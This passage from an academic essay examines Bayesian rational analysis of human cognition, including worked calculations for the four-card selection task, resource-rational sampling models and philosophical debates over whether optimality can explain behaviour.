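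The calculation depends on how common vowels and even numbers are. Oaksford and Chater assumed that both are rare, which they called the rarity assumption. Crupi and Calzavarini give the usual illustration, P(vowel) = 0.22 and P(even) = 0.27, in *Critique of pure Bayesian cognitive science* (2023). They trace these values to Oaksford and Chater's *Optimal data selection* (2003), which presents a revised version of the model. As Reijula describes the later model, the rule can have exceptions. If the rule holds, a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other with high probability, which Oaksford and Chater set at 0.9 in 2007.

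The calculation for the E card starts with each hypothesis at probability 0.5 and the two base rates the same under both. An even number will turn up with probability 0.9 if the rule holds and 0.27 if it doesn't, or 0.585 on average. Seeing one would raise the probability of the rule to 0.45/0.585 = 0.77 and leave 0.78 bits of uncertainty. An odd number would lower it to 0.05/0.415 = 0.12 and leave 0.53 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.585 × 0.78 + 0.415 × 0.53, or about 0.68 bits, so the expected gain is about 0.32 bits.

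For the 2 card, the chance of finding a vowel is 0.9 × 0.22/0.27 = 0.73 if the rule holds and 0.22 if it doesn't. This large difference gives the card an expected gain of 0.20. For the 7 card, the chances are 0.03 and 0.22. A vowel there would be strong evidence against the rule, but under either hypothesis the card will probably show a consonant, which would provide little information, so its expected gain is only 0.07. The predicted order is therefore E, 2, 7, K, as in the experiments.

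The order depends heavily on the inputs. It changes if we repeat the calculation with other base rates or with the 1994 equations, which allowed no exceptions to the rule.

| Equations | Vowels | Even numbers | E | 2 | 7 | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With exceptions | 22% | 27% | 0.324 | 0.200 | 0.066 | 0.040 |
| With exceptions | 19% | 50% | 0.147 | 0.022 | 0.045 | 0.007 |
| 1994 | 22% | 27% | 0.637 | 0.117 | 0.120 | 0 |
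| 1994 | 50% | 50% | 0.459 | 0.049 | 0.311 | 0 |

The second row uses the ordinary alphabet, in which 5 of 26 letters are vowels, and ordinary digits, half of which are even. With these base rates, 7 is a better choice than 2. In the third row, the well-known pair of base rates doesn't quite make 2 the better choice under the original equations. Vowels and even numbers would have to be somewhat rarer. Averaged over the range of base rates where 2 is the better choice, the original gains for E, 2, 7 and K were 0.76, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.

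None of the inputs came from measuring an environment. Oaksford and Chater assumed that the goal was to reduce uncertainty, but a follower of Karl Popper, who held that science advances by trying to refute hypotheses, would say that it was to look for a counterexample. Oaksford and Chater also chose the simplest alternative to the rule and, by convention, gave the two hypotheses equal priors. Changing the priors hardly affects the order of the cards, but the base rates matter a great deal. Reijula notes that Oaksford and Chater supported rarity with plausible general considerations, such as that words divide the world into fairly narrow categories, instead of trying to measure how common the relevant properties are. Crupi and Calzavarini go further and say that the known ranking of the cards led to the rarity assumption.

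Oaksford and Chater acknowledged that a good fit shows only that a rational analysis is a useful way to organize the data. Whether people are rational depends on whether the analysis describes their environment correctly. They argued separately that the properties involved in causal relations really are rare.

Oaksford and Chater also used rarity to explain more than one result. With the rule "if there is an E on one side, there is not a 2 on the other", people choose 2 much more often than 7, and here 2 is the one that could refute the rule. Oaksford and Chater pointed out that "not a 2" covers far more cases than "a 2", so they let the probabilities of negated terms range from 0.2 to 0.5, and those of other terms from 0 to 0.2. Across four kinds of rule, the predicted ranking of the cards correlated 0.92 with how often people chose them. One assumption thus covered 16 data points, although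 they again chose the ranges themselves. They also added 0.1 to every card's gain, because some people choose K even when it has no value. Evans and Lynch explained the effect of negation more simply, by people's tendency to pick whichever cards the rule mentions.

### Revising the theory

In the sixth step, the theorist can go back and change the inputs after seeing the results. Reijula writes that behavioral data enter a rational analysis only at step 5, as a test, which is true of a single pass. But on the second pass the theorist already knows which choices people made, and can pick a goal or an environment that makes those choices optimal.

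Crupi and Calzavarini call the result accommodation rather than prediction. If most participants had chosen E and 7, base rates of one half would have made that choice look optimal too, as the last row of the table shows. The fit to the actual choices is therefore less impressive than if rarity had been the only possible setting.

Revision can also make a model more flexible. In the 1994 equations, K is worthless whatever the base rates. If the model allows exceptions and fixes the base rates, K can be the best card to turn, for instance when 85% of cards have vowels and 80% have even numbers. Assuming rarity everywhere rules this out, so the assumption constrains the model, but only if the theorist is willing to keep it when the data count against it.

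The forgetting curve was already a century old when Anderson and Schooler counted headlines, so they weren't predicting something unknown. The counts were still a test, because nothing about human forgetting could change how often "Reagan" appeared in the newspaper. Larger databases later led to changes in the memory model too, but those changes were at least partly a response to new facts about the environment. By contrast, Oaksford and Chater (1996), in *Rational explanation of the selection task*, modified their model after Evans and Over objected that it could not account for certain experimental results. Those results could no longer count as an independent test of the modified version.

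Chater and Oaksford accept that any behavior can look rational under strange enough assumptions. They reply that a rational explanation has to meet the usual scientific standards, including simplicity, independent plausibility and consistency with what else is known. This is partly convincing, and rarity is not a strange assumption. But plausibility is a weak constraint when the predicted order of two cards can depend on whether even numbers make up 27% or 50% of a deck that participants never see.

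A better test is to set the base rates in the experiment. In *Optimal Data Selection in the Reduced Array Selection Task (RAST)*, Oaksford, Chater and colleagues (1997) had people select cards from stacks of different sizes, which let the experimenters control the proportion of cards matching the second half of the rule. As this proportion rose, people chose those cards less often and the potentially falsifying cards more often, as the model predicts. Reijula considers the evidence from such experiments inconclusive overall. The OECS describes most rational analyses as reconstructions of results already known, but it gives an exception from memory research. Schooler and Anderson (1997) used the method to predict how recency and context would combine to help people complete words.

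## Optimality when computation is limited

Anderson's advice to assume as little as possible about the limits on computation does little harm in the four-card problem, which involves only two hypotheses and four options. In larger problems, the optimal behavior may be impossible for any brain or computer to work out.

### Too many hypotheses

The number of hypotheses that exact Bayesian inference has to update can grow very quickly. Suppose someone is sorting objects into kinds without knowing how many kinds there are. Three objects can be grouped in 5 ways, 10 in more than 100,000 (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014, *One and Done*), and 20 in about 52 trillion. A computer that checked a million groupings a second would need over a year and a half for the 20 objects.

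A problem with many possible answers can still be easy, because a clever method may avoid checking each one. The formula for estimating a speed covers infinitely many possible speeds with a single multiplication. But many Bayesian problems have no general shortcut. *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, 2011) discusses one example, finding the most probable explanation. The task is to find the most probable combination of true and false hypotheses, given some observations and a network of probabilistic dependencies. With thirty hypotheses, there are about a billion combinations.

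This problem is NP-hard, so if P ≠ NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. Accepting an approximate answer doesn't help in general, because it is also NP-hard to find a combination whose probability is close to the highest, or one whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold, however low. Kwisthout (2016) notes in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* that estimating posterior probabilities by sampling is also intractable in general.

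These results concern the hardest cases, and the cases people face may be easier. For example, an algorithm can quickly find the most probable explanation if the network of dependencies is close enough to a branching tree.

### Behaving "as if"

Chater and Oaksford knew of this problem and thought the comparison with birds and aerodynamics answered it, since people need only behave as if they had done the optimal calculation. Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2018), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations*, reply that intractability is a property of the function itself, the mapping from inputs to outputs, and not of any one way of calculating it. Anything that produces the right output for every input has solved the problem, whether or not it uses Bayes' rule.

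They consider five things that "as if" might mean. An unconscious process is still an algorithm, so it faces the same limit. A physical process that isn't a computation would have to do what no known physical system can. (Some researchers thought that soap bubbles could efficiently solve an NP-hard problem, but the evidence didn't support them.) Evolution might have produced the answers in advance, but people can understand endlessly many new sentences, and no brain could store an answer for each. Finding an approximation with a guaranteed maximum error is often also intractable.

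The remaining possibility is that people use heuristics, which are rules of thumb that sometimes give the wrong answer. But a heuristic computes a different function from the ideal one, so a theory based on the heuristic predicts different behavior. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the computational-level theory should then describe the function the heuristic computes.

That conclusion follows on the descriptive reading. On the normative reading, a function can be the ideal solution to a problem even if nothing can compute it. Intractability instead casts doubt on the further assumption that the mind comes close to the ideal, at least if that assumption is meant to hold for every possible input.

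Van Rooij and colleagues would keep rational analysis but add a check on whether the optimal function is tractable. If it isn't, the theorist should look for a restriction on the inputs that holds in ordinary life and makes the function tractable. People could then behave exactly as if they computed the optimal function when given ordinary inputs, and fail on others.

### The best program for a limited machine

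Another remedy is to treat the limits as part of the problem. In 1995 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian defined an agent as bounded optimal if it runs the program that performs best in the environments of interest, out of all those its hardware can run. Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014) applied this definition to psychology in *Computational Rationality*. The theorist specifies a machine, an environment and a utility function, and then derives the best program. For someone trying to detect a faint signal, the machine might be a noisy sense organ with an adjustable threshold, and each program a setting of that threshold. The theorist has to search for the best setting, but the person being modeled doesn't.

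Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, turned the idea into a cycle like Anderson's. The theorist states the problem and its ideal solution, proposes a set of algorithms that the mind might use along with their costs, finds the best one, tests its predictions and revises the assumptions. The best algorithm is the *h* in this set with the highest value of

E[u(result of *h*)] − E[cost of *h*].

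The first term is the average utility of the judgments or decisions that the algorithm produces. The second is the average utility the person loses by not using the same time and mental resources for something else. An algorithm is resource-rational if no other in the set has a higher average utility after this loss is subtracted.

According to Fleig-Goldstein, the philosopher Thomas Icard regards this as a small extension of rational analysis, because the brain is part of the environment to which thinking has adapted. But the computational resources that thinking uses are further unknowns, and Icard calls the approach a "higher-risk higher-gain enterprise".

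Finding the best algorithm can itself take a lot of computation. A person who had to do it would also need to decide how long to spend on it, then how long to spend on that decision, and so on. Bhui, Dorst and colleagues conclude in *The roots of rationality* that bounded optimality can only be approximate. Lieder and Griffiths answer that evolution, development and learning have already found good algorithms, so people don't have to search for them. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* objects that this only moves the intractable problem from the mind to evolution. Evolved algorithms may still be good, but a theorist can't assume that evolution found the best ones.

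### One sample or five

Suppose a person has to choose between options A and B, and the evidence gives A a 0.7 probability of being better. The better option pays 1 and the other pays nothing, so always choosing A would pay 0.7 on average. But the person can't consult this probability directly and can only draw samples, by imagining how things might turn out. Each sample favors A with probability 0.7, and the person chooses whichever option most samples favor.

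With one sample, the person chooses A 70% of the time, and the average payoff is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. With three samples, the chance of choosing A is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784, and the average payoff rises to 0.7 × 0.784 + 0.3 × 0.216 = 0.614. The best number of samples depends on how much time or effort each one takes.

| Samples | Chance of choosing A | Average payoff | Payoff minus 0.02 per sample | Payoff minus 0.01 per sample |
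|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 0.580 | **0.560** | 0.570 |
| 3 | 78.4% | 0.614 | 0.554 | 0.584 |
| 5 | 83.7% | 0.635 | 0.535 | **0.585** |
| 7 | 87.4% | 0.650 | 0.510 | 0.580 |

(Even numbers never help, because the person has to break ties at random.)

Taking one sample is best at a cost of 0.02, and taking five is best at 0.01. Every odd number of samples is best at some cost. A researcher could therefore call someone who chose A 70% of the time optimal by assuming the higher cost, and someone who chose A 84% of the time optimal by assuming the lower one. The model still rules out choosing B more often than A, which isn't optimal at any cost.

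People do behave like the person who draws one sample. When two options pay off at random, people and other animals tend to choose each roughly in proportion to how often it pays, although they would earn more by always choosing the better one. Vul and colleagues argue that they do this because sampling takes time away from later decisions. In their analysis, as Lieder and Griffiths summarize it, a single sample is best if acting takes no more than three times as long as drawing a sample. People should also draw more samples when the stakes are higher. Consistent with this, people in experiments move toward always choosing the better option as the money at stake increases.

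The size of that change is harder to predict. In the example, doubling the payoff has the same effect as halving the cost, so a person whose samples cost 0.02 should go from one sample to five. A person whose samples cost 0.05 should also start with one sample, but should stay at one after the payoff doubles. The researcher can't distinguish these two people by their original choices, and so needs another way to measure the cost.

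The differences in payoff can also be tiny. At a cost of 0.01, five samples beat three by only about 0.001, so evolution or learning would favor five only weakly. Lieder and Griffiths accept that adaptation need not produce the best mechanism when many others do almost as well.

### A realistic norm or a relabeled description

Lieder and Griffiths first call resource rationality a "methodological device" for building models, rather than a new standard for judging people, but later describe it as a "more realistic normative standard". It can be a standard only if the limits are established independently of the behavior being judged. Lieder and Griffiths likewise say that the best heuristic becomes a norm for human reasoning only once researchers have established the limits empirically, for instance by measuring processing speed or memory capacity. They add that, in practice, modelers often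 have to estimate the limits by fitting them to behavior.

If a modeler chooses the penalty for each sample to fit a person's choices, "one sample is optimal for this person" means little more than "this person draws one sample". Calling a system optimal is similarly uninformative if the modeler counts too many of its features as limits. For example, suppose a faulty cash register skips every tenth item. If the fault counts as one of the machine's limits, and the machine can run no other program, then it is running the best program available to it. A norm has to leave open some alternative that the system could have followed but didn't.

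In a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths' article, Bates, Sims and Jacobs object that the approach doesn't restrict what can count as a limit. Theorists can appeal to time in one domain, memory in another and the number of variables in a third. Bates, Sims and Jacobs would use a single limit everywhere, the amount of information a system can carry, which would make it harder to choose a convenient limit for each result.

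People sometimes fall short of this standard, however, so it doesn't count all behavior as optimal. When people judge which way a set of dots is moving, they gather more evidence than the best trade-off between speed and accuracy would require. In research on planning that Lieder and Griffiths cite, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between the quality of their decisions and the time they took, but agreed with the best strategy only about 55% of the time.

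The method has also predicted new behavior, which it could not have done if it only relabeled known behavior. Lieder and colleagues used a computer to search for the best strategies for choosing between gambles whose payoffs people had to uncover one at a time. The search found a previously unknown strategy, in which a person checks only the payoffs for the most probable outcome and stops at the first one that is good enough. In a later experiment, people used this strategy specifically on the problems for which it was best.

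### Levy's argument

Even if the limits are measured well, resource rationality might be the wrong kind of rationality. *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational* (Levy, 2023) distinguishes epistemic rationality, which concerns what to believe given the evidence, from instrumental rationality, which concerns how to achieve one's goals. Bayesian philosophers require rational beliefs to follow Bayes' rule exactly, but most current Bayesian models of reasoning assume that the mind uses approximations. Levy concludes that such models can't show people to be rational in the philosophers' sense, however well they fit the data.

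The main example is a 2013 model by Battaglia and colleagues of how people judge whether a tower of blocks will fall. In the model, people run a rough physical simulation in their heads, and three to seven runs are enough to match their judgments. Later experiments by other researchers found that people can violate probability theory in such tasks by rating "the tower will fall and the red blocks will land in front of the blue ones" as more probable than "the tower will fall". Supporters of the simulation account proposed that this happens because people simulate only part of the scene. If they are right, the model succeeds by predicting a violation of probability theory, so its success is little evidence that people follow that theory.

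One reply is that people are at least approximately Bayesian. Levy answers that a method normally counts as an approximation because someone uses it as a deliberate shortcut or because it comes very close to the right answer, and that neither usually applies to the mind. The first condition seems unnecessary, since a pocket calculator approximates the square root of 2 without intending to. Whether the mind meets the second depends on whether we look at choices or beliefs. In the sampling example, relying on one sample never lowers the average payoff by more than 0.125. Vul and colleagues likewise argue that decisions from a few samples can be almost as good as fully Bayesian ones. But a person who used one sample to estimate the probability that A is better would put it at 0 or 1, even if it were 0.7. Levy is asking about beliefs, and this person's beliefs can be far from ideal even when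 their choices are nearly ideal.

Another reply is that resource rationality should replace the old standard, since nobody can be obliged to do the impossible. Levy objects that this changes the question from epistemic to instrumental rationality. The objection holds for Lieder and Griffiths' formula, which counts only utility and the computational resources used. Levy adds that we still need the stricter standard in science and as a benchmark for other standards.

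The argument doesn't apply to every Bayesian model, though. Estimating a speed from one measurement takes a single multiplication, which a brain might do exactly. Levy mostly discusses reasoning and acknowledges that early Bayesian models often used Bayes' rule without approximations.

### Learning from departures

Fleig-Goldstein defends assumptions of optimality on different grounds, as a way to test models. The same wrong answer from two students in an exam is better evidence of cheating than the same right answer. Similarly, many mechanisms could produce optimal behavior, so finding that people behave optimally reveals little about how their minds work, while a distinctive departure from the optimum reveals more.

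The comparison is with astronomy. Uranus departed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, and these departures led astronomers to Neptune in 1846. They could detect the departures only because the theory made an exact prediction.

Research on categorization has gone through two rounds of this kind. An ideal learner would consider every way of grouping the objects seen so far. People differ from this ideal in two ways. The order of the objects affects their judgments, and they choose each grouping about as often as it is likely to be right, instead of always choosing the likeliest. Sanborn, Griffiths and Navarro reproduced both effects with a particle filter, an algorithm that keeps only some of the possible groupings (the "particles") and updates them as new objects arrive. A filter with 100 particles came close to the ideal, but one with a single randomly chosen particle matched people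 best.

Icard then found in simulations that ten particles outperform one when computation carries no penalty. If people nonetheless make the best use of their resources, the penalty for using extra particles must exceed the benefit. Icard estimated the minimum penalty for a second particle at 1–2% of the difference in payoff between a correct and an incorrect prediction.

This estimate assumes that people are resource-rational, so it can't also be evidence that they are. Fleig-Goldstein says the next step is to use such estimates to predict other results, but leaves this to future research. Astronomers, by contrast, could look for Neptune through a telescope. They also proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but the fault lay in Newton's theory. Until someone measures the resources a second particle requires, we can't tell whether people use only one because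 a second would require too much, or because they don't make the best use of their resources.

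## Whether a norm can be evidence for a description

Icard's estimate of what a second particle costs began with the assumption that people make the best use of their resources and ended with a claim about how their minds work. Many Bayesian explanations move in the same way from what would be ideal to what people do and why. In full, the argument has four premises:

1. People face a particular problem, with a particular goal, environment and set of limits on computation.
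2. The function *f* is the optimal solution to this problem.
3. People's behavior is close to *f*.
4. Evolution, learning or design produced this behavior, and did so because the behavior is close to optimal.

The first two premises concern what would be ideal, the third what people do, and the fourth why they do it. Researchers often skip a step. They may rely on something like premise 4 to predict the behavior in premise 3 before observing it, or they may find a match and treat it as an explanation, going straight from premise 3 to premise 4.

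### Explaining behavior by its purpose

In *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, a 2012 reply to critics, Griffiths, Chater and colleagues defend using a match between behavior and the optimal solution to explain the behavior. They say that Bayesian modelers rarely set out to show that people are optimal. Modelers use the optimal solution as a tool for explaining behavior, and when behavior matches it, the match "may be why people act the way that they do". This is a teleological explanation, like the biologist's explanation that polar bears are white because white fur hides them from seals. It gives a reason why natural selection might have favored one mechanism over another, without implying that evolution was trying to make bears white or brains Bayesian.

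Their example of word recognition shows why such explanations are attractive. People recognize common words faster than rare ones, and the time falls roughly in line with the logarithm of a word's frequency. Many models of reading include a logarithm simply because it fits the data. A Bayesian model by Dennis Norris uses a word's frequency as its prior probability, and the logarithm then follows. In a simplified version, a reader recognizes a word once the evidence brings its log posterior odds up to some threshold, where

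log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio.

If the evidence builds up at a steady rate, each tenfold increase in a word's frequency gives it the same head start and reduces the time it needs by the same amount.

Still, Griffiths and colleagues wrote "may be why". They regard a Bayesian model as an empirical hypothesis about which problem people are solving, and they agree that arguing that people really are optimal requires strong constraints on the model's assumptions. They cite a 2006 study by Griffiths and Joshua Tenenbaum in which people predicted totals from partial amounts, such as a film's final earnings from its earnings so far. The best prediction depends on the prior. A few films earn enormous sums, so the best guess is a multiple of the amount so far. Lifespans cluster around an average, so the best guess of a man's lifespan is nearly the same whether he is 18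 or 40. Griffiths and Tenenbaum estimated these priors from real data and derived the best predictions from them. The study supports the first three premises well but leaves the fourth open.

### Danks's condition

Danks (2008) argued that a teleological explanation also requires the fourth premise, that the behavior occurs *because* it is optimal. In *Explaining norms and norms explained*, Danks and Eberhardt (2009) applied this condition to Oaksford and Chater's work, objecting that it had not shown that the norm "played a causal role in the behavior's existence".

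Taken literally, this condition is too strong, because Bayes' rule itself has no effect on how many offspring an animal has. But animals whose guesses came closer to the rule may have eaten more often, and so could have had more offspring. The evolutionary psychologists Cosmides and Tooby (2021) use a similar condition to decide which norms are relevant. Mathematicians, economists and philosophers developed their methods for modern purposes such as producing scientific knowledge. Cosmides and Tooby think human rationality shouldn't be measured by these purposes, because they played no part in selecting the mind's design.

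The evidence that would meet Danks's condition depends on the process. One can ask the engineer about an engineered device, or test for learning by changing the problem and seeing how the behavior changes. For the observer who reports a speed of 3 after measuring 6, changing the prior or the loss function changes the best report. Suppose the observer's reports drift toward each new optimum, but only when the observer gets feedback about errors. Then error reduction probably produced the reports. This would explain why the observer learned those particular settings, but not why the observer has such a good way of learning.

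Differences between people can provide similar evidence. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes research on a fast-paced video game in which players differed in how precisely they could move. Researchers measured each player's precision in simple tasks, assumed that each made the best choices given that precision, and predicted differences in how they played. If players each play in the way that suits their own precision, a habit they all share can't fully explain their choices.

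Evolution is harder to study because fossils don't preserve guesses. Ideally, researchers would show that the ability once varied, that offspring inherited the variation, and that individuals nearer the optimum had more offspring. Comparing related species is more practical. If water birds that catch fish from above corrected for the bending of light, while their relatives on land did not, that would be some evidence that the correction exists because it is useful.

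Few rational analyses come with evidence of this kind. Reijula argues that their models often explain only how optimal behavior depends on the environment, not how people's actual behavior does. Explaining actual behavior also requires meeting Danks's condition.

*Metaphysics of the Bayesian Mind* offers a more general way to meet the condition. Suppose that people sort objects into categories with a particle filter, which comes close to the Bayesian ideal but gives results that depend on the order of the objects. From categorization alone, we couldn't tell whether people use this algorithm because of its accuracy, because of the order effect, or for some other reason. But suppose that people also come close to the ideal in language, causal learning and intuitive physics, using different algorithms with different quirks. All the algorithms then have accuracy in common, so accuracy is the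 natural explanation for why people use them.

The argument is reasonable, though its author admits that research on these algorithms is at an early stage. The argument also depends on the cases being independent. If evolution produced one general-purpose mechanism and the brain reused it in every domain, the many domains would count as one case. And if modelers can find a Bayesian model for nearly any behavior, the convergence would be evidence about modelers. The paper answers the second worry by requiring more than a shared Bayesian form. A model of causal learning should attribute the same specific abilities to people as a model of categorization that relies on causal knowledge. This prediction could be false, so it is a real test, but nobody has yet carried it out on the scale the argument needs.

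### When a match isn't a match

The third premise can fail even when the data fit a Bayesian model closely. Eberhardt and Danks, in *Confirmation in the Cognitive Sciences*, point out that many experiments compare the model's posterior with the *proportion* of participants who choose each answer. If the posterior gives hypothesis A a probability of 0.9 and 90% of participants choose A, researchers count this as a success. But the usual justifications for Bayesian inference imply that each person should choose the option with the highest expected utility. If every correct answer is worth the same, all participants should choose A.

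Differences between participants' priors don't generally justify the model. Suppose half of the participants give hypothesis A a prior probability of 0.6 and the other half give it 0.4. If each chooses the likelier of hypotheses A and B, the group splits evenly. Now they see evidence that is three times as probable under A as under B. The first half raise their probability for A to 0.82 and the second half to 0.67, so everyone chooses A. Applying Bayes' rule to the group's original 50–50 split would predict that only 75% choose A.

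Another defense is that such matching was optimal in the environment where it evolved. For example, food might appear at site X with probability 0.75 and otherwise at site Y. Two animals each choose a site, and neither eats if both choose the same one. If one animal goes to X with probability *q*, the other can expect 0.75(1 − *q*) at X and 0.25*q* at Y. These are equal when *q* = 0.75, so at equilibrium both animals match the probabilities. Eberhardt and Danks reject this defense. The animals' situation is very different from that of a participant alone at a computer, and to meet Danks's condition someone would have to show that competition of this kind shaped how people choose.

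The account in which people decide from a single sample is more promising, because it attributes matching to the time that further samples would take. But if people use a shortcut, the optimality of the full calculation can't by itself explain why they use that particular shortcut. In *Keeping Bayesian models rational*, Danks and Eberhardt (2011) argue that psychologists who connect Bayesian models to algorithms also need an account of what makes an *algorithm* rational. Without one, they argue, psychologists lose the main attraction of rational models, which is to explain why people behave as they do.

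### Rationality as a premise or a conclusion

Crupi and Calzavarini distinguish two ways of using rational analysis. In constructive rational analysis, the researcher assumes that people are rational as a working premise and uses the assumption to build a model. Nothing is wrong with this, in their view, as long as the researcher doesn't treat success in building a model as evidence for the premise. In inferential rational analysis, the rationality of the behavior is the conclusion:

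1. A non-Bayesian model, A, already accounts for the data.
2. A researcher develops a Bayesian model, B, that accounts for the same data.
3. The researcher declares that the data can't decide between A and B.
4. The researcher prefers B because it also makes the behavior rational.
5. The researcher concludes that people are rational.

Crupi and Calzavarini object to the third and fourth steps. Even when two models fit the same data, the data favor a model that predicted them over one that a researcher adjusted to fit. Crupi and Calzavarini make this complaint about the model of the four-card problem. The fourth step infers an "is", that people reason in this way, from an "ought", that they should. The more familiar is-ought fallacy makes the reverse inference, from how things are to how they should be.

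They concede that researchers seldom make the argument this openly, and that it is less common in research on perception. Their examples are mixed. In a 2003 paper on how people generalize from examples, Neville Sanjana and Tenenbaum wrote that their Bayesian model fit better and, "more importantly", had a "principled rational foundation". That gives weight to a norm, but they also reported a modest, consistent advantage in fit, and effects of sample size that contradicted other approaches, so they weren't using the norm to choose between models that fit equally well.

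Bayes' rule helps show when the fourth step is legitimate. If A and B give the data equal probability, the data leave the odds between them unchanged, and any preference for B has to come from the prior odds. Suppose the optimal model had turned out to be right in three out of four comparable cases that researchers eventually settled. The odds would then start at 3 to 1 in favor of B and stay there. This is a good argument, but it depends on how often evolution and learning arrive at the optimum. If Bayesian inference were the ideal way to reason but nothing had ever pushed minds toward it, its being ideal would be no reason to prefer B. A researcher who chooses B on these grounds can't then count B as new evidence that people are rational, since their rationality was the reason for choosing it.

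The objection therefore has more force against some norms than others. If a function has the lowest expected loss in a given environment, that is a mathematical fact, and together with Danks's condition it can support a description without any "ought". Other defenders of Bayesian models appeal to Dutch book arguments. For example, someone who gives both rain and no rain a probability of 0.6 should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and another 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. That person spends $1.20 and gets back $1 whether or not it rains. This guaranteed loss is a reason to avoid such beliefs, but it is evidence about people's actual beliefs only if something like the threat of such losses helped to shape them.

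More than one model may satisfy even a sound norm. Eberhardt and Danks note that no method reaches the truth faster than Bayesian updating in every possible world, but that the same is true of some non-Bayesian methods.

There is also a good reason to prefer B that is unrelated to rationality. If the Bayesian model of reading had to produce a logarithm, while its rival could have accommodated a square root just as easily, then finding a logarithm favors the Bayesian model even though both fit. Crupi and Calzavarini would accept this, since here B predicts what A only accommodates. They object that Bayesian modelers have often accommodated results instead of predicting them.

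### Does describing belief require norms?

The psychologists Shira Elqayam and Jonathan Evans went further in *Subtracting "Ought" From "Is"* (2011), arguing that psychologists should stop treating norms as theories of reasoning. They hold that theories of competence, roughly Marr's top level, are "descriptive, 'is'-type theories". They also argue that norms bias research on the processes of thought. For example, psychologists may infer from a correct answer that someone reasoned slowly and analytically, though quick guesses and careful reasoning can each produce right or wrong answers.

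Some respondents argue that norms are unavoidable. According to *Open Peer Commentary*, a summary of the debate on a Middlebury College site, Achourioti, Fugard and Stenning agreed that no single formal model defines rationality but denied that description alone is enough. They argued that some norms are constitutive, which means they determine what a piece of reasoning is. Similarly, a description of a chess game that left out the rules would list only physical movements, and we couldn't use it to identify a blunder. Nor can we call an inference invalid until we know which kind of inference the person was attempting.

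*Metaphysics of the Bayesian Mind* extends this idea from reasoning to belief itself. It argues that belief has a normative essence, meaning that a complete definition of belief has to mention how one ought to reason. The argument starts from Marr's point that different algorithms can carry out the same computation. Bayesian models define a degree of belief by its causal powers, such as its tendency to rise when supporting evidence comes in. Any creature with enough of these powers has the belief, whatever other powers it has. For example, Mr. Spock of *Star Trek* might use an algorithm without the order effect that humans show in categorization, but he could still believe that an animal is a Labrador. A creature that could draw almost none of the inferences it ought to draw would have no beliefs at all. The rational powers are therefore essential to belief, and the irrational ones depend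 on the algorithm.

On this view, findings of human irrationality don't refute a Bayesian theory of belief, but some findings could. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum has proposed that when people strengthen a cherished belief in response to evidence against it, a "psychological immune system" is working properly to protect their sense of self. If he is right, protecting the self might be as essential to belief as responding to evidence.

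This is the most ambitious answer to Elqayam and Evans, but it doesn't justify the fourth step of inferential rational analysis. People who turn over the wrong cards still have beliefs about the cards, so we can't use the essence of belief to determine which model of their choices is correct. The argument also assumes that Bayesian norms are correct and that Bayesian psychology succeeds, so it can't support either claim. And someone who rejects the norms could accept the same list of causal powers as a definition of belief without calling those powers rational, in which case the definition would only describe belief.

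### Bayesian models without optimality

Tauber and colleagues propose keeping the mathematics of Bayesian models but treating optimality and description as separate claims. To be optimal, a model needs a prior and likelihood that match the environment, whereas a descriptive model needs ones that match the person's own assumptions.

They illustrate the difference with three gamblers. All three are coherent Bayesians, but only the one with the right prior and likelihood does well. As a numerical example, suppose 10% of the coins in a bag are biased and land heads 80% of the time, while the rest are fair. Someone draws a coin and tosses three heads in a row.

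| Gambler | Believed share of biased coins | Believed chance of heads for a biased coin | Posterior that this coin is biased | Predicted chance of heads next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right about both | 10% | 80% | 31% | 59% |
| Wrong prior | 50% | 80% | 80% | 74% |
| Wrong likelihood | 10% | 20% | 1% | 50% |

The second gambler would pay 65 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads, and would lose almost 6 cents on average. The third would pay 45 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on tails, and would lose about 4 cents on average. Neither has made a mistake in applying Bayes' rule, so showing that a person is coherent is not enough to show that the person is optimal. A descriptive Bayesian model can represent all three gamblers, and the modeler has to find out which one a given person resembles.

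A descriptive model can also drop part of Bayes' rule. Crupi and Calzavarini point to one of Tauber and colleagues' case studies, whose model includes "conservatism", a tendency to revise beliefs less than the evidence warrants. The psychologist Ward Edwards demonstrated this tendency in a classic experiment in the 1960s. One bag holds 700 red chips and 300 blue ones, and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. Someone picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, replacing each one, and gets 8 red and 4 blue. The odds that this is the mostly red bag are (0.7/0.3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, which is a probability of 0.97, but people typically estimate it at between 0.7 and 0.8.

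On the optimal approach, these answers are errors, or else the modeler has misidentified the problem. A descriptive modeler can build the conservatism into the model, for instance by raising the likelihood to a power *c* between 0 and 1. An answer of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1, and 30^*c* = 3 gives *c* ≈ 0.32. Without assuming that 0.32 is a good value to have, the modeler can then ask whether the same person has a similar *c* in other tasks, or whether *c* changes when the person trusts the source of the evidence less.

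Crupi and Calzavarini's own example of a Bayesian model without optimality concerns Linda, a character invented by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Linda is 31, single and outspoken, studied philosophy and cares about discrimination. Most people think it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, which can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Crupi and Calzavarini suggest that people are responding to how much the description *raises* each probability. Suppose it lowers the probability that Linda is a bank teller from 0.02 to 0.01 but raises the probability that she is a feminist bank teller from 0.003 to 0.006. The description then supports the statement that she is a feminist bank teller, even though that statement is still the less probable of the two.

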